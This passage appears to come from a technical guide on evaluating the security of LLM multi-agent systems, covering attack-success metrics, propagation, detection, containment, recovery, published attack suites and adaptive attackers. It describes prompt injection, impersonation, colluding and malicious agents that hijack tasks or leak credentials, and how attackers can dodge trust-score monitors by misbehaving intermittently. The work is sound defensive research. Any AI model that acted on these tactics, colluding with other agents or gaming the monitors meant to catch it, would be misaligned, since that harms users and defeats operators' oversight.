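An attack that requires a difficult action will fail against a system that can't perform that action. CAMEL, a multi-agent system in which agents work through role-play, had the lowest ASRs in much of ACIArena. On medical questions with GPT-4o-mini, its hijacking ASR was 0%, but its benign utility was 7%. AutoGen, another multi-agent system, had a hijacking ASR of 47% and a benign utility of 67%. An and colleagues conclude that CAMEL may fail to carry out the injected instructions.

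A defense can produce the same pattern by leaving a capable system unable to do most of its tasks. When An and colleagues added AGrail, a defense that uses an agent to run security checks, to the software-writing system MetaGPT, the hijacking ASR on coding tasks fell from 79% to 12%. But benign utility also fell, from 58% to 7%, and utility under hijacking attacks fell from 31% to less than 1%.

When the attacker only wants the task to fail, a less capable system looks more vulnerable rather than safer. TAMAS, for example, counts an attack by a Byzantine agent as successful if the output is misleading or the task fails, so it can count failures that would have happened without the attack.

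One correction is to compute ASR only on tasks that the system completes without an attack, as Liu and colleagues did when they counted how often colluding agents turned right answers into wrong ones. This works when the attacker's goal is to spoil the user's task. If the goal is a separate action, the evaluator can have the user openly request a harmless version of it. Suppose the coder installs a named package in only 12% of runs when the user asks for it. An ASR of 10% would then be close to the most an attacker could expect, and the defense would deserve little credit for the 90% of attacks that failed.

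### Measuring how far an attack travels

An and colleagues' Propagation Vulnerability Index (PVI) gives more weight to successful attacks that start far from the final response. The evaluator makes each agent i malicious in turn and measures the attack success rate, ASRᵢ. The distance Lᵢ is the smallest number of links between agent i and the final response.

PVI = sum over agents of (Lᵢ / sum of all distances) × ASRᵢ

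Take a chain with three possible malicious agents at distances 1, 2 and 3, and suppose their ASRs are 60%, 30% and 10%:

PVI = (1 × 60% + 2 × 30% + 3 × 10%) / (1 + 2 + 3) = 25%

The plain mean is 33%. PVI is lower because attacks weaken as they travel along this chain. If the ASRs were reversed, so that the most distant agent had an ASR of 60%, the mean would still be 33% but PVI would be 42%.

When every agent is equally far from the final response, as the specialists in a star often are, PVI equals the plain mean and adds no information about propagation. PVI also measures distance by the shortest path through the topology, which may differ from the path the attack took. Since ACIArena scores the final response, PVI would miss a package that the coder installed mid-run if the final answer was clean.

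Measuring contamination at each agent fills some of these gaps. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) contaminates only the first agent in a four-agent chain running on GPT-4o-mini. Across 300 runs, it records which later agent first produces contaminated output, and how often contamination appears in any agent, in the last agent and in all four. A defense could leave the any-agent rate high while reducing the last-agent rate to zero, which would mean it contains attacks without preventing them.

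Evaluations of larger groups should also measure how fast an attack spreads. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tracks the share of 30 agents that have adopted the attacker's goal at each time step, and the longest chain of agents that the attack passed through. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the backbone, the attack had reached 28% of agents by step 20 and eventually reached 60% to 80%, so an evaluator who stopped at step 20 would have missed more than half of the spread.

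*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) borrows the reproduction number from epidemiology, defining it as the average number of further agent sessions that one unsafe session makes unsafe before it recovers or is isolated. If an unsafe session makes an average of 0.2 others unsafe per round and stays active for four rounds, the number is 0.8. The expected outbreak is finite when the number is below 1. In this example, if all sessions are identical, the average outbreak size is 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5, including the first session. A large outbreak becomes possible when the number is above 1. The calculation assumes a very large population, so counting the affected agents directly is more informative in a five-agent system.

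### Detection, false alarms and exclusion

The detection rate is the fraction of malicious items that the defense flags, and the false-alarm rate is the fraction of honest items that it flags. An item can be a message or an agent, and evaluators must state which.

*Don't Trust Your Upstream* (2025) proposes T-Guard, a defense that checks messages and controls access between agents. Its message checker detected about 94% of attacks and had a false-alarm rate of about 3.5%. Even with these good rates, most of the alarms an operator sees could be false if attacks are rare. If 100 of 10,000 messages were malicious, the checker would raise about 94 correct alarms and 347 false ones, so nearly four in five alarms would be false. In a test where half the messages are malicious, almost all of its alarms would be correct.

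Wrongful exclusion is the share of honest agents that the defense removes at least once during a run. It can be high even if the false-alarm rate per message is low. If each honest agent sends 20 messages, each message has an independent 3.5% chance of a false alarm, and one alarm is enough for quarantine, the defense excludes 51% of honest agents on average. Trust scores are supposed to prevent this by basing removal on a pattern of alarms instead of a single one. Evaluators should also record which roles the defense removes, because the five-agent system can manage for a few rounds without a reviewer but not without its coder.

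Li and colleagues report that DynaTrust has an average defense success rate of 92.4%, compared with 48.7% for an earlier defense. They also report false-positive rates. Both measures are necessary because a defense that immediately quarantined every agent would stop every attack but would also quarantine every harmless agent.

Rounds until exclusion is the number of rounds from an agent's first malicious act to its removal. An average can mislead because the number depends on the pattern of misbehavior, as Jamshidi's trust rule shows with the values from the earlier example and exclusion below 0.3. If the researcher agent misbehaves in every round, its trust falls from 0.80 to 0.58, 0.40 and then 0.26, so exclusion takes three rounds. If it alternates between bad and clean rounds, exclusion takes nine rounds. If it follows each bad round with two clean ones, its trust never drops below about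 0.41, so the system never excludes it.

That last agent has no exclusion time. Leaving it out of the average would make the defense look faster because it missed an attacker. The evaluator should report the share of malicious agents that the defense never excludes, and calculate the median exclusion time over all malicious agents, treating "never" as longer than the run. *DART* (2026), a reputation system for agents, adds a penalty based on each agent's most recent tasks, which is meant to catch intermittent attackers. Testing that penalty would require varying how often the malicious agent misbehaves.

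### Containment, recovery and cost

A system can exclude a compromised agent too late to prevent harm. *Airlock* (2026), which studies how to contain compromised agents while a system is running, uses a home assistant with a corrupted schedule entry. Once the assistant reads the entry, shared memory carries the corruption into every later turn. Requests arrive every two seconds and about 30% of them switch a lamp, so every ten seconds of delay allows about 1.5 more lamp commands. Stopping the agent prevents a command only if the stop reaches the right site before the command takes effect.

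Spread before containment should therefore count the agents, memory entries and pending actions that the attack has affected by the time containment takes effect, as well as the harmful actions already carried out. Timing should start at the attacker's first action. *Don't Trust Your Upstream* reports an average blocking time under one second, but that excludes the agents' processing time, which matters if a harmful command is waiting to run.

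Recovery time runs from containment until the system is working normally again. A defense can shorten it by restoring an agent's permissions too early, so evaluators should report early restorations separately. *SCOPE-DT* (2026), a containment method for agents that operate digital models of physical systems, reports them separately for 4,644 simulated cases per method. Suspending the whole system never restored permissions too early, but took 29 seconds longer than necessary on average. SCOPE-DT took 4.2 seconds longer than necessary and restored permissions too early in 0.93% of cases. The recovery times came from models of each method, so these figures illustrate the tradeoff better than they predict real-world performance.

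A system can also recover and then relapse. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026), a group counts as recovered when a measure of the attackers' influence over six honest agents stays below 0.75 for three rounds in a row. After the attackers were removed, all four test groups recovered within nine rounds, but all four relapsed between rounds 48 and 56. A 20-round test would have missed these relapses. Groups whose attackers were replaced or neutralized did not relapse, but the experimenters watched them for only 55 and 60 rounds, compared with 90 for the groups that relapsed. With only four runs per condition and unequal observation periods, the experiment can't show that replacement works better than removal.

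Residual damage is whatever the attack leaves behind after containment: poisoned notes, altered files, leaked passwords and permissions that other agents still hold. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, measures the completeness of a rollback over every discovered item derived from the original corruption:

rollback completeness = derived items repaired / derived items discovered

The denominator includes only the damage that was traced, so a system can score 100% while an untraced paraphrase of the attacker's content is still in memory. In a test, the evaluator knows what the attacker planted and can search for its effects independently of the defense. Some damage, such as leaked passwords and sent emails, can't be undone and needs to be counted separately.

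Published measurements of recovery are scarce. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found rollback in 27 of 435 works, and almost all of those 27 described it without measuring how well it worked. The survey proposes measuring how often recovery succeeds, how much legitimate data it loses and what resources it uses.

Recovery can itself cause harm. If a payment request times out, the payment may have failed, gone through or still be in progress, and an agent that retries without checking may pay twice. In *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security*, Retinraj (2026) audited 12 single-agent traces of interrupted actions like this. Ten were complete when judged only by whether the intended result existed at the end, but this fell to eight when the actions taken along the way were also checked.

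Cost includes computing, delay and the time of any human reviewers. Cost per completed task is a fairer measure than cost per run. Suppose a run costs $1.00 without the defense and $1.40 with it, while task completion falls from 80% to 70%. The cost per run rises by 40%, but the cost per completed task rises by 60%, from $1.25 to $2.00.

### Cooperative resilience

Several of these quantities describe one curve, which falls after an attack and then partly or fully recovers. *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues, 2024) compares such a curve with a reference curve from undisturbed runs. It divides the time after the disruption into a failure period, which ends at the lowest point, and a recovery period. The failure profile F is the area under the disturbed curve divided by the area under the reference curve over the failure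 period, and the recovery profile G is the same ratio over the recovery period. A value of 1 means the disruption made no difference.

resilience = (t + F × d₁ + G × d₂) / (t + d₁ + d₂)

Here t is the time before the disruption, and d₁ and d₂ are the lengths of the failure and recovery periods. Suppose the five-agent system normally completes 10 tasks per hour and an attack begins after 10 hours. Over the next 4 hours, the system completes 24 tasks instead of 40, so F is 0.6. Over the final 10 hours, it completes 80 instead of 100, so G is 0.8.

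resilience = (10 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 10) / 24 = 0.85

The time before the attack counts as perfect performance. If the same attack had begun after 100 hours and done the same damage, the score would be 0.97. Evaluators should therefore start every attack at the same point, or report F and G separately.

*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, December 2025) turned the method into a benchmark. Groups of people and groups of GPT-4 agents harvested apples from trees that regrow only if some fruit remains. In nine scenarios of differing severity, a bot overharvested throughout and the experimenters removed apples at random. The score combines four indicators (apples left, trees left, equality of consumption and how regularly each participant eats) through a harmonic mean, so one bad indicator lowers it sharply. Human groups were more resilient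 than GPT-4 groups. Communication helped the GPT-4 agents, but they still did badly when removals were both frequent and severe.

The benchmark's printed formula for F and G integrates the ratio of the two curves over time, so the profiles grow with the length of the period. The 2024 version gives 1 for an undisturbed system and is the one to use. The benchmark also replaces each group's own reference curve with a baseline shared by all groups. A shared baseline is important for comparisons because a system that completes hardly any tasks can match its own undisturbed record perfectly. For example, CAMEL scores 7% on medical questions, which would leave an attacker little to disrupt.

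Cooperative resilience is most useful for attacks on availability, where the harm is lost work. It can be badly misleading for data theft, since the system may be running at full speed an hour after the attacker has copied all the data.

### A minimum report

An evaluator can use the following table for the five-agent system. It gives separate figures for each type of attack and shows the raw counts beside every percentage.

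| Measure | What to count | Divide by | Report with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-run ASR | Runs in which the coder installs the attacker's package | All attacked runs | Attempts allowed, and how the evaluator verified success |
| Attack outcomes | Immediate refusals, delayed refusals, failed attempts and successes | All attacked runs | How often the coder installs a harmless package when the user asks |
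| Benign utility | Tasks completed with no attack | All tasks | The same rate without the defense |
| Utility under attack | User tasks completed during an attack | All attacked runs | Share of runs in which the attack also succeeded |
| Detection rate | Malicious messages or agents flagged | All malicious messages or agents | Share of messages or agents in the test that were malicious |
| False-alarm rate | Honest messages or agents flagged | All honest messages or agents | Expected share of false alarms in normal use |
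| Wrongful exclusion | Honest agents removed at least once | All honest agents | Roles of the removed agents |
| Rounds until exclusion | Rounds from an agent's first malicious act to its removal | Nothing: give the median | Share of malicious agents never excluded |
| Spread before containment | Agents, memory entries and pending actions affected | Total of each kind | Harmful actions already carried out |
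| Recovery time | Rounds from containment until normal performance returns and lasts | Nothing: give the median | Length of observation, relapses and early restorations |
| Residual damage | Affected items still unrepaired | All affected items the evaluator can find | Damage that nobody can reverse |
| Cost | Money, computing time and human review | Completed tasks | Added delay per run |

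## Running fixed attack suites

A fixed attack suite is a set of attacks that an evaluator writes before the test and does not change in response to the defense. For the five-agent system, a small suite might pair each of 50 coding tasks with four versions of the attacker's web page, for a total of 200 cases.

Fixed suites are good for comparing defenses because every defense faces the same attacks on the same tasks. They are also good for regression testing, which means rerunning old tests after each change to see what it broke. For regression testing, the evaluator should compare results case by case, because a new backbone could stop 15 attacks that used to succeed and let through 15 that used to fail, leaving the attack success rate (ASR) unchanged at 10%.

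A suite also gives a lower bound on how vulnerable the system is, but the average ASR sets that bound too low. Suppose the four pages succeed on 1, 2, 3 and 14 of the 50 tasks. The average is 10%, but an attacker who knows which page works best can use it every time and succeed on 28% of tasks. If the 20 successes fall on 18 different tasks, an attacker who can match the page to the task succeeds on 36%. The best page's success rate may be partly due to luck, so the evaluator should rerun that page on new tasks before relying on the rate.

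### Four published suites

TAMAS and ACIArena are the broadest published suites for multi-agent systems, and two others cover attacks that they miss. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2025) introduces BAD-ACTS, in which the malicious agent cannot perform the harmful action itself and has to persuade another agent to do it. *PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the link between a planner and an executor, and includes attacks that waste computing resources.

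| Suite | Cases | Tasks | Attacks | Models attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAMAS (2025) | 300 attack cases, 100 harmless tasks | Education, finance, healthcare, law, news | Six types, including colluding and contradicting agents | Ten, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-32B |
| ACIArena (2026) | 1,356 cases built from 28 attacks | Math, code, science, medicine | Hijacking, disruption and exfiltration, through an agent's inputs, profile or messages | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-7B |
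| BAD-ACTS (2025) | 238 core harmful actions | Travel, personal assistance, financial articles, code, debate | A malicious member, direct prompt injection, corrupted tools | Eight, including GPT-4.1, Llama 70B and Qwen3 |
| PEAR (2025) | 84 user tasks, 120 malicious requests, 1,680 injected cases | Banking, Slack, travel, office work | Harmful actions, privacy leaks, resource exhaustion | GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 models |

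The evidence is older than it looks from the publication dates. Kavathekar and colleagues presented TAMAS at ACL in July 2026, but its newest backbone models date from 2025, and all three of ACIArena's date from 2024.

### Running a suite step by step

1. Freeze the suite. Save the tasks, attack texts, tools and success checks under a version number, and leave out any task that helped tune the defense.
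2. Run the tasks without an attack, and note whether the system ever performs the attacker's action unprompted.
3. Check that each attack arrives. If the researcher never opens the attacker's page, the attack fails without testing anything. Report the ASR over all runs, and also over the runs in which an agent read the planted text.
4. Run every case with and without the defense. Reset the files, shared memory and trust scores each time, or a poisoned note from case 12 may change the result of case 13.
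5. For attacks by a malicious member, repeat the case with that member in each role.
6. Score from the tool log where possible. On 100 sampled BAD-ACTS runs, Nöther and colleagues found that rules applied to tool calls agreed with human reviewers 98% of the time, compared with 80% for a language model judge. The judge often rejected attacks that had succeeded in a slightly different way from the one specified.
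7. Report each attack separately and keep the traces, so that a later regression test can compare individual cases.

With 50 tasks, four attacks and five roles, the fifth step requires 1,000 attacked runs without the defense and another 1,000 with it, not counting repeats.

The BAD-ACTS attack suite is only partly fixed, because it specifies the malicious agent's goal but has a language model write that agent's messages. This model is always the same as the honest agents' backbone, so changing the backbone also changes the attacker. Qwen3 had the lowest overall ASR of the eight models, but it may have been a poor manipulator as well as a cautious target. For regression testing, the attacker's model should stay the same when the system's backbone changes.

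### Choosing tasks that need more than one agent

If one working agent can finish a task alone, a compromised colleague may do no visible damage, and the system will look more robust than it is. An and colleagues tried to avoid this when they selected tasks for ACIArena. They took candidates from six existing benchmarks and had a language model rate each one from 1 to 5 on three qualities:

- Complexity is how much reasoning the task takes. A score of 4 means at least four steps or some difficult math or code.
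- Decomposability is how naturally the task splits up. A score of 5 means at least three well-defined, independent subgoals.
- Ambiguity is how much the task leaves open. A score of 1 means that it is fully precise.

They kept tasks with high complexity, high decomposability and low ambiguity, and avoided open-ended work such as creative writing, where it is hard to tell whether the attack caused a strange result. The currency-conversion script would meet these criteria moderately well. It splits into finding a rate, writing code and testing it, but "the current exchange rate" is ambiguous until the request names a source and a time.

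ACIArena's results suggest that many of its tasks don't need several specialists, even if they split up easily. In Self-Consistency, one of ACIArena's six systems, five agents answer independently and an aggregator combines their answers. With no attack and GPT-4o-mini as the backbone, this system solved about 74% of the math tasks and 53% of the coding tasks. AgentVerse, whose agents have different roles and criticize one another's work, solved 74% and 58%.

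TAMAS and PEAR divide the tools among agents, which makes it harder to complete tasks without collaborating. Each domain in TAMAS has four agents with their own tools, and a typical task needs at least two or three of the agents. PEAR's planner can inspect the environment, but only its executor can change it. An evaluator using other tasks could silence each agent in turn and keep the tasks where the completion rate falls.

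### Where the attack enters

Kavathekar and colleagues wrote ten cases for each of TAMAS's six attacks in each of five domains, so a percentage for one model, attack and configuration is based on 50 cases. Two of the attacks, direct prompt injection and impersonation, change the user's request. Impersonation adds a false claim that someone in authority has approved a harmful action. Indirect prompt injection arrives in a tool's output. The other three attacks change agents' system prompts. One makes agents collude, and another creates a Byzantine agent, which here means one that returns false or useless results. The third creates two contradicting agents, which have similar jobs but give conflicting results.

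They tested ten backbones in each of three AutoGen configurations: Magentic-One, which has a central orchestrator; Round Robin; and Swarm, which uses handoffs. They also tested seven of the ten in a centralized and a decentralized configuration of CrewAI. The table shows their published ASRs, in percent, averaged over the backbones.

| Attack | Magentic-One | Round Robin | Swarm | CrewAI centralized | CrewAI decentralized |
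|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | 82 | 79 | 68 | 60 | 52 |
| Impersonation | 78 | 80 | 82 | 67 | 61 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 27 | 56 | 52 | 35 | 43 |
| Byzantine agent | 44 | 47 | 47 | 49 | 58 |
| Contradicting agents | 10 | 23 | 14 | 21 | 33 |
| Colluding agents | 4 | 13 | 3 | 12 | 8 |

Attacks on the user's request were the most effective in almost every case. Kavathekar and colleagues suggest that impersonation works because agents prioritize instructions from apparent authorities. A trust score would help little here because every agent is honest and the malicious text is part of the user's own request. Checking the claimed authority against a record outside the conversation would be more promising.

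Indirect prompt injection depended most on the configuration, with an average ASR of 27% in Magentic-One and 56% in Round Robin. It also depended on the backbone. In Magentic-One, it succeeded in 16% of cases against the five proprietary models and 39% against the five open-weight ones. In Round Robin, the figures were 38% and 75%. The configurations may differ because every agent gets a turn in Round Robin, including the one with the malicious tool, while Magentic-One's orchestrator may never call on that agent.

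An average over the six attacks would hide most of this. Magentic-One's average is 41%, half its rate for direct prompt injection. An attacker who can edit the user's request would have no reason to choose a weaker attack.

### Why collusion scored so low

The main summary of TAMAS reports a success rate of 2–16% for collusion, although results for individual backbones range from 0% to 34%. These rates are low partly because an attack counts as successful only if both colluding agents call their malicious tools. At least one agent did so in 10–48% of cases, depending on the backbone and configuration.

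The agents also seem to have hardly coordinated. With GPT-4o in Round Robin, at least one agent called its tools in 48% of cases and both did in 6%, so their individual rates add up to 54%, or an average of 27% each. Two independent malicious agents that each called their tools 27% of the time would both do so in about 7% of cases, which is close to the collusion score in this configuration.

Two published figures for Llama-3.1-8B in Round Robin contradict each other. Both agents reportedly called their tools in 34% of cases, but at least one did so in only 20%. At least one figure must be wrong, and the 34% is the highest collusion rate in the benchmark.

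*MAStrike* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) reports stronger collusion attacks, which reached an ASR of 61.8% against Claude Opus 4.7 and 55.6% against GPT-5.5 by choosing which agents to compromise and revising failed attacks. Its tasks and success condition differ from those in TAMAS, so the gap between the two papers' results doesn't measure how much the revisions helped. Still, given these results, TAMAS's low score is poor evidence that collusion rarely works.

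In TAMAS, Kavathekar and colleagues also tested a malicious agent that relied only on persuasive language, and it failed with every backbone, domain and configuration. They suspected that current agents resist persuasion fairly well. But BAD-ACTS, which relies on a malicious member manipulating its peers, reports overall success rates from 40% for Qwen3 to 82% for Llama 70B. The failure in TAMAS therefore reflects its persuasive prompts more than how agents in general respond to persuasion.

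### Which agent the attacker controls

An and colleagues found that the most harmful agent to compromise depends on the attacker's goal. In CAMEL running on GPT-4o, compromising the critic did the most harm when the attacker wanted to hijack the task. When the goal was disruption, the most harmful agent to compromise was the task specifier, which turns a request into a detailed assignment. For exfiltration, they name the assistant in their overall summary but the user proxy, which stands in for the user, in their results for math tasks. The most harmful agent also changed with the goal in AutoGen and AgentVerse on math tasks.

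Self-Consistency and LLM Debate, the two systems that combine several answers, were more predictable. With GPT-4o on math tasks, the aggregator was the most harmful agent in both, whatever the attacker's goal, which makes sense because a malicious aggregator can ignore all the honest answers. In the five-agent system, the aggregator writes the final reply but cannot install anything, so the most harmful agent to have compromised may be the aggregator for misinformation and the coder for malicious packages.

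PEAR locates the weakness more precisely by injecting the same malicious goals at different stages. When GPT-5-mini planned and GPT-5-nano executed, Dong and colleagues found the following ASRs:

| Where the injection entered | Harmful actions | Privacy leaks |
|---|---|---|
| The planner's initial input | 82% | 73% |
| The planner's message to the executor | 61% | 53% |
| The executor's report to the planner | 76% | 57% |

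They argue that a misled planner corrupts the whole division of the task, while a misled executor usually corrupts only one part. The executor's report may be more dangerous than the planner's message because the planner reads it before deciding what to do next. But when they altered an agent's system prompt instead, Gemini 2.5 Flash performed harmful actions in 85% of cases, whether the agent was the planner or the executor.

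Nöther and colleagues make each agent in BAD-ACTS malicious in turn, but exclude cases where the malicious agent could perform the target action itself. Their main results count a harmful action as achieved if the attack works with at least one choice of malicious agent. This is reasonable for an attacker who can choose which agent to compromise, but it raises the ASR just as repeated attempts do, because the attacker gets several chances.

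This matters for the paper's conclusion that malicious members are more effective than prompt injection. Direct prompt injection had an ASR of 36% to 64% across the six models it was tested on, and corrupted tools had an ASR of 14% to 59%. But direct injection has no choice of position, so part of the malicious member's advantage may come from its extra chances. Even with those chances, malicious members had an ASR of 40% on Qwen3, compared with 41% for direct injection.

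### The task and the attacker's goal

Without defenses, ACIArena's attack success rates are highest in code generation. The table averages GPT-4o-mini results over the five systems that An and colleagues tested in every domain.

| Domain | Hijacking | Disruption | Exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 69% | 72% | 69% |
| Math | 20% | 57% | 42% |
| Science | 24% | 24% | 18% |
| Medicine | 22% | 27% | 23% |

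Individual systems did much worse. On coding tasks, hijacking succeeded 100% of the time against LLM Debate and MetaGPT, a sixth system tested only on code. It succeeded 95% of the time against Self-Consistency, 81% against AutoGen and 48% against AgentVerse. CAMEL had the lowest rate, 20%, but it completed only 14% of coding tasks even when it was not under attack.

An and colleagues attribute these results to programs being long and full of instructions, which makes an extra malicious line easy to add and hard to notice. The success check may also contribute. For example, one hijacking attack counts as successful if the attacker's web address appears in the system's final response, whether or not the proposed code would run. An operator whose coder executes code should also check the tool log for a completed connection to the attacker's server, which is a different harm from a suspicious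 line in an answer.

The 100% for MetaGPT also shows why a baseline from another experiment is a poor substitute for a new one. When An and colleagues tested defenses, the undefended rate was only 79%. Comparing a defense with the 100% figure would overstate its effect by 21 percentage points.

BAD-ACTS divides harm more finely, into 17 categories. With six of the eight models, the malicious agent got unsafe code into the output every time, though this category seems to contain only a handful of actions. On average across the models, impersonation and toxic content succeeded less often than unwanted advertising or denial of service (refusing the user's legitimate request). Nöther and colleagues argue that safety training has concentrated on harmful text and transfers imperfectly to harmful actions.

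PEAR's 120 malicious requests test a simpler attack, in which the user makes a harmful request openly, with no legitimate task to disguise it. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 systems complied with 81% to 93% of requests for harmful actions and 69% to 81% of requests for private information. These are failures to refuse, and a single agent might fail in the same way.

Resource exhaustion attacks had an ASR of 100% against the three GPT-5 configurations and 73% to 92% against the three Gemini configurations. An attack counts as successful if the system reaches its time limit or its maximum number of retries. Dong and colleagues note that larger models tend to reason longer, so they are more likely to run out of time. The evaluator should measure how often harmless tasks of similar length also hit the limit, because otherwise slowness could be mistaken for the effect of an attack.

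### Communication structure

Researchers have used tests like these to find out which arrangement of agents is safest. In an early example, *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that when some agents were faulty, a hierarchy, in which one agent directs others that also talk to each other, lost less performance than flat or linear groups.

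Nöther and colleagues report an apparently opposite result in BAD-ACTS, where centralized and sequential environments seem safer than the hierarchical one for most models. BAD-ACTS measures completed malicious actions, a different harm from the lost performance that Huang and colleagues measured.

Reading BAD-ACTS as a comparison of structures also has a more basic problem, which is that each environment has its own tasks, tools and roles. Averaged over the eight models, the ASR was 73% in the hierarchical environment, which writes financial articles, and 50% in the centralized personal assistant. But code generation is also centralized, and its average was 68%. The two centralized environments therefore differ by nearly as much as the gap that structure is supposed to explain.

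TAMAS makes a better comparison because it keeps the tasks the same. Kavathekar and colleagues report higher safety scores for CrewAI than for AutoGen and suggest that CrewAI benefits from assigning tasks to agents at the start. However, one backbone, Llama-3.1-8B, strongly influences this result. It scored 77 in centralized CrewAI, while no other backbone scored above 42. Without it, the centralized CrewAI average falls from 37 to 30, and the other six backbones average 31 in Magentic-One. In the sequential configurations, CrewAI still leads among these six, 27 to 21. Assigning tasks at the start may therefore help groups without an orchestrator, but the evidence that it helps centralized groups comes from a single small model.

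In ACIArena, CAMEL and AgentVerse have four agents each but very different attack success rates, and An and colleagues conclude that topology alone is not enough to judge a system. An operator choosing between a star and a chain would learn more by running both with the same roles, tools and tasks than by looking up which did better in a published suite.

### Reruns on newer models

*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, October 2026) reports TAMAS and ACIArena results for newer models. With no guardrail, GPT-5.6 Terra had an ASR of 7.6% on the paper's TAMAS cases and 24.0% on its ACIArena cases.

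Both figures are far below the original ones. The five TAMAS attack types that Kachuee and colleagues list averaged between 44% and 55% in the original experiments, depending on the configuration. For the ACIArena systems and domains they used, the original GPT-4o-mini results have an unweighted average of 64%. The newer backbone probably accounts for much of the drop, but the attack cases differ too. Kachuee and colleagues used 355 TAMAS attack cases instead of the original 300 and left out contradicting agents. From ACIArena, they used 1,000 attack cases on math and code and left out CAMEL.

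*CASPIAN* (2026), a study of attack detection, used a different selection, combining 258 attack cases from ACIArena with 300 from TAMAS. It ran these and 169 harmless tasks on four frameworks. An "ACIArena score" could therefore refer to quite different tests, so a report should state which cases the score covers.

A low score on an old suite also doesn't carry over to attacks outside it. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (August 2026) tested an attack that steals a user's credentials. The attack succeeded in 99% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 100% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 96% with GPT-5.2 and 40% with GPT-5.4. With Sonnet 4.6, the multi-agent system leaked credentials in 100% of trials and a single agent in 97%, so using several agents made little difference.

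Model developers can train against published suites, which makes a falling ASR harder to interpret each year. Evaluators can keep the old suite unchanged for regression testing, add a set of unpublished attacks, and report the two results separately. If the new backbone does well only on the published set, it may have learned to recognize those particular attacks.

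## Testing against adversaries that adapt to the defense

An adaptive adversary changes its attack using knowledge of the defense or feedback from earlier attempts, and it can succeed where every attack in a fixed suite fails. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its own safety rules). Most of the defenses had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Two defenses that add markings or reminders to the prompt had let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but an automated search succeeded against each more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injected instructions, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%.

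These defenses protect a single model or agent, so the percentages don't apply to multi-agent systems. But a multi-agent defense tested only against attacks that predate it could be just as fragile.

### Fixing the defense first

The evaluator should finalize the defense before tuning the attacker against it. Suppose an attacker learns to keep the researcher's trust just above the quarantine threshold of 0.3, and the developer responds by raising the threshold to 0.5. The old attack fails, but this only shows that the new threshold stops an attack designed for the old one. An attacker who knew about the change would keep the researcher's trust above 0.5.

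An attack that works against one model can be much less effective against another. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) replayed 62 successful attack sequences from a benchmark in which one language model attacks another, running each sequence three times against each of three models. The sequences succeeded in 67% of trials against the model they had originally beaten and in 12% of trials against the other two. A revised defense could likewise look much safer when tested with old attacks, even if attacks newly tuned to it would succeed just as often.

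Fixing the defense means fixing the role prompts, backbone versions, screening model, trust rule, thresholds and replacement policy. Trust scores still change during a run, but their starting values and update rule stay the same. The full procedure is:

1. Freeze the defense under a version number.
2. Choose one or more levels of knowledge for the attacker.
3. Set the budget, including attempts, computing time and any hours of human work.
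4. Run the attacker on development tasks with the defense off. If it rarely succeeds, improve it before going on.
5. Turn the defense on and tune the attacker on the same development tasks.
6. Freeze the attacker's method too, and score it on tasks that neither side has used.
7. Plot ASR against budget, with a separate curve for each knowledge level and one for the undefended system.
8. Read the traces of successful attacks to check that they did real harm and didn't just fool the scoring program.

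If the developer changes the defense after seeing the results, the attacker gets a new budget and the evaluator needs new scoring tasks.

### What the attacker knows

"Adaptive" can refer to two abilities. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, call an attacker defense-adaptive if it knows how the defense works, and iterative-adaptive if it revises its attack after seeing the results of earlier attempts. An attacker can have either ability without the other. For example, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory*, assume an attacker who watches the agent's run and refines the attack, but has no access to the defense. A good result against that attacker doesn't show whether the defense would work against one who knows its design.

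Nasr and colleagues measured how much knowing about a defense helps an attacker. They tested MELON, which runs an agent a second time without the user's request and looks for tool calls that occur in both runs. An automated search for attacks reached an attack success rate of 76% when the attacker didn't know about the defense, and 95% when the attacker had full knowledge of the paper and code. Testing only the less informed attacker would have underestimated how vulnerable MELON was.

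For the five-agent system, the evaluator could use four levels. The third matches the attacker in the test specification.

| Level | What the attacker knows | What it learns from each attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The product's public description | The final answer |
| 2 | All roles and tools | Whether the coder installed the package |
| 3 | All roles, tools, defense rules and thresholds | Whether the coder installed the package |
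| 4 | The same, plus model weights and current trust scores | The complete trace |

*To trust or not to trust* (2025) proposes a trust system for multi-agent groups. It dismisses attackers who craft messages to evade its trust evaluation as unrealistic, because they would need feedback from trust scores, which are internal to the system. This is a weak reason to skip the test, since a malicious member can observe whether its peers act on its messages and can estimate its own score if it knows the update rule. The paper concludes that its system is robust to adaptive attacks based on a discussion and an experiment with short bursts of malicious activity.

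An attacker who knows more can always ignore the extra information, so in principle more knowledge should never lower the attack success rate. If it does, the better-informed attacker was badly designed. In Jain and colleagues' benchmark, when the defending model remembered the conversation, an attacker with the standard instructions succeeded in 17 of 54 runs, while one with instructions tailored to that memory succeeded in only 8 of 54. For each level of attacker knowledge, the evaluator should therefore report the success rate of the best attack found at that level or any lower one.

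### The budget and the ASR curve

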